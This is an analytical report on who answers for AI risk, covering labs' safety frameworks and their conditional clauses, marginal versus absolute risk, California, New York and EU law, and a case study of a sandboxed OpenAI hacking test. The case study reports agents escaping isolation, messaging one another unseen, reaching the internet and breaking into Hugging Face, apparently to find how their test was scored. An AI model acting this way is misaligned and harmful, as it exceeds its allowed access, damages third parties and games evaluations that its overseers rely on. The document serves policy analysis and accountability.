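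OpenAI attached conditions to that right. It would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. A regulator would at least learn from the announcement that the standard had fallen. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is less reassuring, because if the rival's safeguards are very weak, a company's own could be slightly stronger and still inadequate.

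Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This wording makes it hard for an outsider to identify any safeguard that the company would have to keep if its rivals had none.

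Rivals' conduct affects the three companies' commitments differently. Anthropic's appendix can require the company to do more if a rival is careful, while OpenAI's clause can allow OpenAI to do less if a rival is careless. Google DeepMind left open how much of its framework it would keep if others did not follow. An auditor comparing frameworks should check whether such clauses raise or lower what a company must do, as well as whether they exist.

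### How much difference one company makes

All these clauses assume that one company's restraint may achieve little. Whether that is true depends on how the harm comes about, as two simple calculations show.

Suppose that five companies each run an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.90%. If one company withdraws, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94%, so the marginal risk from that company is 0.96 percentage points. The five marginal risks add up to 4.80 points, nearly the whole total. The remaining 0.10 points is the chance that two or more companies have accidents in the same year, in which case at least one accident would still happen if any single company withdrew.

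Suppose an attacker needs an AI model's help to build a weapon. Five companies each offer a weakly guarded model, and help from any one of them gives him a 10% chance of success. If one company withdraws its model or fixes its safeguards, he can use another, and his chance is still 10%. The marginal risk from each company is therefore zero, and the five marginal risks add up to zero, although the total risk is 10%.

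In the second case, each of the five companies can truthfully report that it adds nothing to the danger. A regulator who added up their reports would wrongly conclude that there was no danger.

A company might make its promise depend on others because its own safeguards may achieve nothing unless the others adopt them too. Suppose a successful attack has a 10% chance of happening and would do $10 billion of damage, and each of five companies could secure its model for $50 million. Together they could remove the $1 billion expected loss for $250 million. A company that pays alone spends $50 million and protects nobody, but once four have paid, the fifth can remove the entire expected loss with its own $50 million. A promise to act if the others do is therefore sensible, and a rule for all five would be better still.

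A company cannot use the same reasoning to excuse its accident risk, because lowering its own risk lowers the total, whatever other companies do. Sabotage by a misaligned model inside Anthropic is more like an accident than like an attacker choosing among models, because Anthropic runs the systems, decides what they may access and can monitor them. Its appeal to a collective action problem is therefore strongest for weapons that an attacker could build with anyone's model, and considerably weaker for the behaviour of its own systems on its own computers.

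Anthropic could reply that withdrawal changes what rivals do. Suppose one of the five companies stops, and a rival takes over its customers and hurries so much that its own yearly accident risk doubles from 1% to 2%. The total risk is then 1 − (0.99³ × 0.98), or 4.91%, slightly worse than before. If the rival's risk rises only to 1.5%, the total falls to 4.43% and the withdrawal has helped. So the argument against a lone pause depends on how strongly rivals would react, which nobody has measured well. The argument also concerns leaving the market, and gives little reason not to spend more on safety while staying in it.

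The attacker's case also changes if one model is much better than the others. If the best model would raise his chance of success from 10% to 15%, its marginal risk is five percentage points, and its developer cannot argue that rival models would have helped him as much. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead therefore makes some sense, because the marginal risk of a leader's model is close to its total risk.

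### Parfit's answer and its limits

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the excuse that "it would have happened anyway" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died whatever she did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

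Parfit also had to keep innocent people out of the group. The man would have survived if the two shooters and some stranger had all acted differently, but the stranger did nothing to him. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the attacker's case, that group is the five companies with weak safeguards, and it would not include a sixth company with a well-guarded model.

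This refutes the idea that a company bears no responsibility if its own conduct adds no risk, but it doesn't settle whether the company should stop. Nobody benefits from the second bullet, whereas Anthropic claims that staying in business lets it do safety research, demonstrate practical safeguards and advise governments. Under Parfit's principle, an act of this kind may be wrong, so it could still be justified if those benefits are real and large enough. Blame presumably also depends on what a company could have known about its rivals' safeguards.

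The principle doesn't make any one company responsible for the risk either, since none of the five can reduce the attacker's chance of success by acting alone. Parfit supports a duty to take part in a joint solution. For a company, that could mean accepting inspection, supporting a common rule and saying publicly what it would do if others did the same.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports found

Anthropic's reports rate both marginal risk and absolute risk. Absolute risk usually means the whole risk that a company's systems pose, whatever others do. But in the first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, it means the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's own.

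That definition captures much of what Parfit wanted. In the attacker's case, a company with weak safeguards could not excuse itself by pointing to its rivals. It would have to report an absolute risk of 10%, because the attacker would succeed that often if every company were equally careless. In one place, the July policy instead uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk remaining after the company's own safeguards, so readers need to check which meaning a given figure has.

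In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and known weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from new weapons as low in both marginal and absolute terms, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic doubted that it could reduce this risk to very low without too great a loss to society, because stricter blocking would also obstruct useful research in the life sciences. It concluded that the benefits to society of its continued AI development outweighed the drawbacks.

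Anthropic added the caveat that by building powerful models, it may help other developers build similar ones sooner. They can train on its models' outputs (distillation) or infer its methods, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. Those developers may not have comparable safeguards. Anthropic was unsure whether faster progress was harmful overall, since it leaves the world less time to prepare but might also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states.

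Acceleration is a problem for the idea of marginal risk, because a company measures the risk it adds against what its rivals would do anyway. If its own success makes the rivals' models more powerful, it helps raise that baseline, and its measured contribution shrinks. A fair calculation would compare the present world with one in which the company had never pushed ahead, but nobody knows much about that world.

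Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also saw signs that its models were speeding up AI research. It had no plans to release Model 2, a stronger internal model, but was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before, and biological risk as low but not negligible.

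In its August report, Anthropic again assessed both absolute and marginal risk, and again admitted that it speeds up other developers. Mowshowitz summarises the routes as distillation, rivals' use of Claude in their research, the spread of Anthropic's research and the investment that its profits encourage. He thinks the report omitted another route, which is that competitors push harder when they are behind. Anthropic still found that its work passed the cost-benefit test, but Mowshowitz replies that the company can't be objective about that.

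### Who checks the ratings

As long as Anthropic rates the industry-wide risk from systems like its own as low, it doesn't have to justify itself on the basis of marginal risk, so it doesn't need the extra approval from the board and the trust. Mowshowitz points out that nobody has strictly defined the difference between very low, low and medium. He would lean towards calling the misalignment risk medium.

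METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined the February report's section on automated research and concluded that the section did not adequately support its finding (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and its own earlier research had found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a substantial acceleration of AI research before full automation.

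This is a criticism of the argument, and the risk could still have been very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept both objections while allowing for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. An outside review that takes months can easily lag behind the system that most needs checking. Neither the February report nor METR's review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than the ones they covered.

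METR can publicly judge Anthropic's reasoning but can't stop a release. The July policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the company has removed so much from the published version that outsiders could not assess it. The trust can request a review at other times. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

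His larger complaint is about the loss of what he calls if-then commitments, in which a company says in advance what it will do if a model crosses a certain threshold. He expects developers to move the threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that falls below it, so he does not think the thresholds are meaningless. But he wants companies to keep their commitments even when doing so requires sacrifices and seems pointless, because a commitment that companies drop under pressure can't reassure anyone.

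Anthropic has a reasonable defence of flexibility. It found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, and it now prefers to ask what a convincing safety argument would have to show. Its earlier rules had sometimes tied it to details of little value. In 2024 it reported completing some tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Mowshowitz accepts that companies would never write strict rules if they could never relax them, but he thinks the bar for relaxing them should be much higher, especially when a new model is about to cross a limit they set.

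Both sides can be right about different clauses. A three-day delay in testing harms nobody, and a company should be free to improve its tests. But the old pledge not to proceed without adequate safeguards set a limit on the risk itself. Removing it took away the main promise that outsiders could have invoked against Anthropic in a close race. The detailed reports that replaced it give outsiders much more material to argue with. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but now values them because they disclose embarrassing failures that Anthropic could have kept quiet. Anthropic explains much of its conduct, but the policy creates no outside body that can impose consequences.

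### Risks outside the frameworks

A framework can also leave a risk unowned by never mentioning it. Anthropic sets its priorities by considering how much damage is likely, whether AI plays a clear role beyond that of other technologies, whether history makes the scenario plausible, and whether there would be time to respond to early warnings. It handles matters such as child safety, self-harm, political bias and the effect of AI on jobs through its usage rules and separate research, which may be valuable but fall outside the thresholds and the promises to delay.

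The August report surprisingly omits cyberattacks from its core threats, even though cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks the company needs to deal with the threat in practice. OpenAI included cybersecurity in its April 2025 framework, alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. The same revision removed persuasion from the capabilities OpenAI tracks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own list in September 2025, so it has promised to watch for models that can change people's beliefs on a large scale.

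A framework can name a risk without including any safeguard against it. Anthropic warns that automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries. Its planned measures would help prevent theft, catch misbehaving models and expose suspicious insiders. Mowshowitz objects that they do nothing about the power a company or government would gain by using the technology as intended.

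The frameworks are weakest on harms that build up across companies, such as the flood of accurate bug reports at curl and the slow loss of trust in what people read online. Neither would count as a catastrophe under Anthropic's criteria, and a developer could keep every promise in its framework while both got worse.

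## What the law makes a developer answer for

Unlike a company's own safety framework, a law can give an outside body the power to punish the company. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Since August, the European Commission has been able to fine the developers of the most capable models. How far these powers reach depends heavily on what each law defines as a risk.

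### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law requires these companies to publish a framework and follow it, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

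With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, misleads the public about its risks, or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a hospital attacked with a stolen model would have to rely on other laws.

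The duty to follow one's own framework matters most because it turns a published promise into a legal obligation. But the act sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can limit its obligations by promising less. It can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general must apply the framework as written, including any escape clauses. For example, a developer that promised to delay a model only while it was ahead of its rivals would not break the law by continuing in a close race. A lapse such as Anthropic's missing bioweapon classifiers would be a violation only if the promise was part of the framework the company had adopted under the act, not just another company policy.

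It is also unclear how the attorney general would learn of a violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. A California Assembly committee analysed an earlier version of the bill that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted version doesn't require them. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, which makes tips more likely.

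### Harm from a "single incident"

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

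The definition therefore excludes harm that builds up. An earlier draft was wider and covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. If an AI agent defrauded 100,000 people of $20,000 each over a year, the loss would be $2 billion, and under that draft a prosecutor could easily have called it a scheme. Under the enacted wording, she would have to argue that 100,000 separate frauds were one incident.

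The slow loss of public trust doesn't meet the definition, because it has no single incident and writing plausible falsehoods is not on the list of conduct. The flood of bug reports at curl doesn't meet it either. Even a sudden event can fall outside it. The flash crash of 2010 was arguably a single incident, but selling shares is not theft, and under SB 53 a fall in the value of equity is not property damage, so none of the $1 trillion that briefly vanished from the stock market would count.

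The duty to report incidents is somewhat broader than the definition of catastrophic risk, but the additional incidents it covers are still events at one company. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or a loss of control of a model if either results in even one death or injury. It must also report when a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

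Two details of SB 53's wording weaken the excuse that rivals' models are just as dangerous. A model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so the presence of other causes doesn't excuse its developer. The act also exempts information that people could easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. In the earlier example, where an attacker could get help from any of five weakly guarded models, no company could claim this exemption by pointing to the other four. SB 53 therefore deals better with many developers that each enable one disaster than with many that each add a little to a slow decline.

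### Auditors and shutdown orders in California

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits in California. SB 813 lets the state give auditors with proven expertise a further credential as independent verification organisations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The article notes that the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear.

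Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared they would fragment standards. Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can therefore check whether a developer followed its framework, as SB 53 requires, but has no legal minimum to judge the framework against.

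Nine days later, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward. The preamble to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and to AI agents that had defeated their developers' security. Newsom also asked experts whether the state needed stronger powers. In November they recommended mandatory standards and independent testing, and said companies should have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also proposed an emergency shutdown power for when a company refuses to contain its own system.

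Officials could use this "kill switch" if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* emphasizes that the recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and that the state has no such authority today. The power would strengthen officials' ability to hold a developer to account for a risk that is already its responsibility, because it applies to developers that still control their models. It would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people already run on their own machines.

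### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it makes large developers publish their safety protocols, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. A company that operates nationwide would also have to check other states' legislation, such as Illinois's SB 315.

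Congress has imposed no comparable duty. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions a proposal to make developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits. The phrase "duty of care" has come up mainly in a debate about children. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a Senate bill would require online platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that keep minors engaged, while the House passed a bill without that duty. Axios describes the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, as the main federal law on AI so far. It punishes the person who publishes the image and makes platforms remove it within 48 hours, so its duties fall on publishers and platforms rather than developers.

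Federal law could also remove duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a weak national standard that displaced state law would leave developers less accountable for some risks than they are now.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models "with systemic risk". Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create. The provider must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

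None of that money goes to victims. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people claim damages, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

The act presumes that a model is capable enough for these duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a capable model has these duties only if it also poses a systemic risk as the act defines it. Such a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale to the products that companies build on the model.

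A voluntary Code of Practice, which experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Hacker and colleagues explain that providers who sign and follow it benefit from a presumption that they comply with the parts of the act it covers. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
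- loss of control over a model;
- offensive hacking;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must assess manipulation even if their own safety frameworks leave it out. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this open-ended search will lead companies or the AI Office to deal with discrimination or false information in practice, because the focus is on the four named risks.

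### Risks that weaker models share

Their main criticism concerns the word "specific". If it refers to whole categories of risk, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with hacking or produce disinformation. If it refers to the level of risk, help with hacking qualifies when the best models make an attack much more likely or more damaging than weaker ones do. The broadest reading would include any risk from an ability that advanced models have, even if weaker models have it too, so mass discrimination and false information could count.

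Hacker and colleagues would prefer the generous interpretation but conclude that the law supports the one about levels of ability. The AI Office's guidelines treat the relevant abilities as unique to the most advanced models. The act also identifies those models by benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough.

The EU definition of systemic risk measures how much risk a model adds compared with weaker models, so a risk can be high in absolute terms and still not count as systemic. Suppose an older, weaker model and a new one each create a 10% yearly chance of some grave harm. The new model adds nothing to that risk, so the risk is not systemic. Another harm, with a 1% yearly chance under the old model and 3% under the new one, may well qualify, although it is much less likely.

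Real harms fall into this gap. Image models well behind the frontier can produce fake nude pictures of real people, and biased answers from any model can affect hiring or lending. A model may also stop counting as among the most advanced when a better one appears, even if just as many people still use it for the same things.

It is sensible to regulate only a few models, because a clear threshold spares small companies and lets officials concentrate on the most likely sources of disaster. Hacker and colleagues accept these reasons, but want the law to state openly that it exempts some companies for convenience, and to define systemic risk separately. That would keep legislators from assuming that an exempt risk is small, but it would not make anyone responsible for a risk that hundreds of ordinary models share.

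The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering harms of this kind. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the harm they do to elections, public debate, fundamental rights and public health, however advanced the technology. If AI-written falsehoods spread on such a platform, the platform has this duty even when nobody can identify the models that wrote them. Large platforms in the EU therefore answer for part of the loss of public trust, though each has to examine only its own service.

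### What general law adds

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on existing laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

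NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This is a weak defence for a company whose own agents did the damage, though it may be a good argument for a rule that binds the whole industry. An American court rejected a similar excuse in a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe. It found the owners of a tugboat careless for not fitting a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

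Public nuisance law is relevant to diffuse harm because it protects things that a community shares, and the state can act without proving each resident's loss. In the OpenAI case, though, the harm still comes from one company's systems. Courts have not tested whether the same law could be used against a dozen chatbot makers that had each slightly lowered public trust.

### A negligence claim, step by step

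Most people who suffer harm will have to sue for negligence, which means showing that someone's carelessness injured them. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out what a claimant in the United States has to prove, though the details vary by state. The claimant must show that each point is more likely true than not.

One hypothetical claimant is a hospital patient who gets stroke treatment too late because thieves have used a stolen AI model to shut down the hospital's computers. Another is a man who reads false claims about a vaccine on many websites over several years, refuses the vaccine and falls seriously ill. Various AI models wrote most of what he read.

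**Duty.** The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care. Courts now define this broadly, as a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others, so it rarely decides a case. The stroke patient faces some difficulty because people usually have no duty to prevent crimes by strangers, with exceptions such as when the defendant actively increased the danger. The man who read the falsehoods may never have used any defendant's product, so a developer could argue that it owed him no duty.

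**Breach.** The defendant must have taken less care than a reasonable developer would. Leaving a dangerous model on an unprotected server clearly fails this test, but it is much harder to say how many false sentences a reasonable chatbot may produce. Choi notes that software experts have argued for years about what reasonable practice is, and suggests courts might judge AI developers by the customs of their profession, as they judge doctors. That standard would catch obviously bad practice but protect a developer whose habits were normal for the industry. In the vaccine case, every developer may have met the standard, and the claim would then fail.

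**Causation.** The claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that the connection was not too remote. The stroke patient may fail if investigators can't tell which model the thieves used. If five models are equally likely, the chance for each is 20%, and the law requires more than 50%. She could lose against all five companies even though one of them supplied the tool.

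The vaccine case would be hard even with perfect records. They might show that one developer's model wrote 8% of what the man read, but he would probably have refused the vaccine even without that 8%. The same is probably true of every other developer's share. American courts often make an exception when each of two causes would have been enough by itself, as with Parfit's two shooters, but the exception helps much less when no single contribution would have been enough.

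Developers cannot avoid responsibility just by blaming the model. Choi thinks a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible, even if it could not have predicted exactly what the system would do, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable. He thinks the developer has a stronger defence when somebody else has retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour.

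The claimant must have suffered **damage**, meaning an injury that the law recognises. Both claimants meet this requirement because they are physically ill, but many other victims do not. Courts often reject claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits, partly because such losses can spread without limit. Curl's maintainers lost working hours, and a society that no longer trusts what it reads has lost something more valuable, but neither loss is a physical injury. Risky conduct that has not yet hurt anyone gives no grounds for a claim.

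A negligence claim has a better chance when a single product interacted directly with the victim. Reuters reports that more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI concern a mass shooting in British Columbia, and that eight states have sued over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. In such cases, the conversation records can show which model produced which responses. The parties then dispute whether the company was careless and how far the user's own decisions broke the causal link.

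Criminal law leaves another gap, because most serious crimes require intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that is given a lawful goal and pursues it by hiring people online for small jobs that together make up a crime. The user intends nothing illegal, the hired people don't know the plan, and the agent cannot legally have criminal intent. A prosecutor would struggle to charge anyone, although the developer or the user might still have to pay damages for negligence.

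### Fault or strict liability

If claimants struggle to prove carelessness, a legislature could stop requiring them to. The BSA, whose members sell software, opposes this. Its paper *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation* argues that each company should answer for what it controls, because developers and deployers know different things and can take different precautions. It adds that if a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill, blaming the egg supplier makes no sense.

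The argument is strongest when a deployer has misused a sound product. It is weaker when the product was already defective when the developer released it and the deployer had no good way of discovering the defect. Duties that depend on what each company knows also give companies a reason not to find out. And a patient with a claim against a developer, a cloud company and a hospital may have to work out which of them was careless before any of them pays her.

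The case for strict liability is that it puts the cost of harm on whoever can best find ways to prevent it. A developer that pays for every accident has a reason to use everything it knows about its model, and the victim does not have to examine the model. Choi accepts this logic but argues that if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, the rule works only as a deterrent. He says that may be exactly what people want if they think AI is not ready for release. American courts seem unlikely to impose strict liability on their own. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that they probably won't impose it on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful.

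The EU has moved towards strict liability through its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the whole sum from any of them.

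National courts enforce the directive through each member state's law, and the remedy is compensation. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. A hospital could not recover its own losses, though its patients could claim for their injuries. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, so the directive does not cover some open-weight models.

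Under strict liability, the stroke patient would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless. The man who refused the vaccine would benefit much less. He would still have to identify a defective product and link it to his illness, which is hard when many models each had a small influence and each may have worked as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

### Which harms each law reaches

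In the table, "empty" means the law gives nobody a duty or a remedy that fits the harm, even if it covers some of the same companies.

| Regime | Disaster caused by one advanced model | Injury to one person | Systems of several companies reacting to one another | Harm that builds up from many models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Provider must assess and reduce the risk; Commission can fine it | Provider reports serious incidents; no compensation | Mostly empty; each provider assesses its own model | Mostly empty, unless the risk is specific to the most advanced models |
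| EU Digital Services Act | Empty for developers | No direct compensation | Covered only where it affects a large platform | Large platforms must assess their own part |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals can claim if the product was defective | Compensation without proof of fault | Possible if a defect in one product contributed | Empty |
| California SB 53 | Developer must follow its framework and report; up to $1 million per violation | Report of an injury after theft or loss of control; no compensation | Empty, unless one model materially contributed in a listed way | Empty |
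| US negligence law | Damages if a careless developer can be identified | Damages, if the claimant proves all four steps | Doubtful, because no one may have foreseen it | Empty |
| California nuisance and unfair-competition law | Court orders and penalties; OpenAI case pending | Limited; the state sues for the public | Untested | Untested |

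## When several organisations share in one failure

Even when a single AI system does the damage, several organisations have usually played a part. One company trains the model, another designs the test it is going through, and a third writes the software that should have contained it. The victim may have left a password exposed. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed. To find out whether any of them was still responsible for the risk, an investigator can list who designed, tested, hosted, connected and used the system, then ask what each knew, controlled and had agreed to do.

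Reed and colleagues draw on the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it had knowledge and control at the same time. Agreements can move a task, such as checking a network connection, from one company to another, but they bind only the companies that made them. The last party in the chain, whom Reed and colleagues call the recipient, experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it.

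### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test in a closed environment, without the safeguards it puts on its public products, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, AI agents in the test reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories, among other things. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

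OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks because the test's designers had not realised that some of the flaws could not be exploited.

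| Organisation | Part in the chain | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trained the models, ran the test and hosted the environment | Staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July | The models, the network and whether the test went ahead |
| ExploitGym's developers | Designed the tasks | Apparently not that some were impossible | The tasks |
| JFrog | Wrote a program that OpenAI used to supply the agents with software | One flaw, after OpenAI reported it on 6 July | Repairs to the program, but not OpenAI's copy of it |
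| Hugging Face | Ran the platform that the agents entered | Nothing about the test | Its own security |
| Some Hugging Face users | Left their login credentials exposed online | Perhaps nothing | Their own credentials |

Everyone in the table could have made the attack harder, but only OpenAI could have prevented it without knowing about any particular flaw, by stopping the test. Its staff had reasons to do so. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the JFrog program. OpenAI shut that copy down, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the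 internet again the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. It concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same facts as a failure to act on several warnings. An organisation can hardly use its staff's failure to pass on a warning as an excuse, since it decides who reports to whom. OpenAI had the knowledge and the control at the same time. It was also a customer of Hugging Face, so it had presumably accepted terms of use that forbid breaking in.

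### Who found out, and who has answered

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about something else in its own network prompted OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July its staff found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

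The first outsiders to question OpenAI in detail did so at its invitation. Three researchers worked on its premises for a total of six days. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it decided which dates the researchers would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, but that virtually all the records it read dated from 7 July or later.

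The researchers' remit excluded the incidents in May, OpenAI's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They could describe what the agents did but not judge why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue, which matters more for deciding who is responsible. METR also admits that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its findings, and it had access to more than a thousand complete transcripts. Still, a company is only partly accountable to outside examiners if it chooses them and sets their questions.

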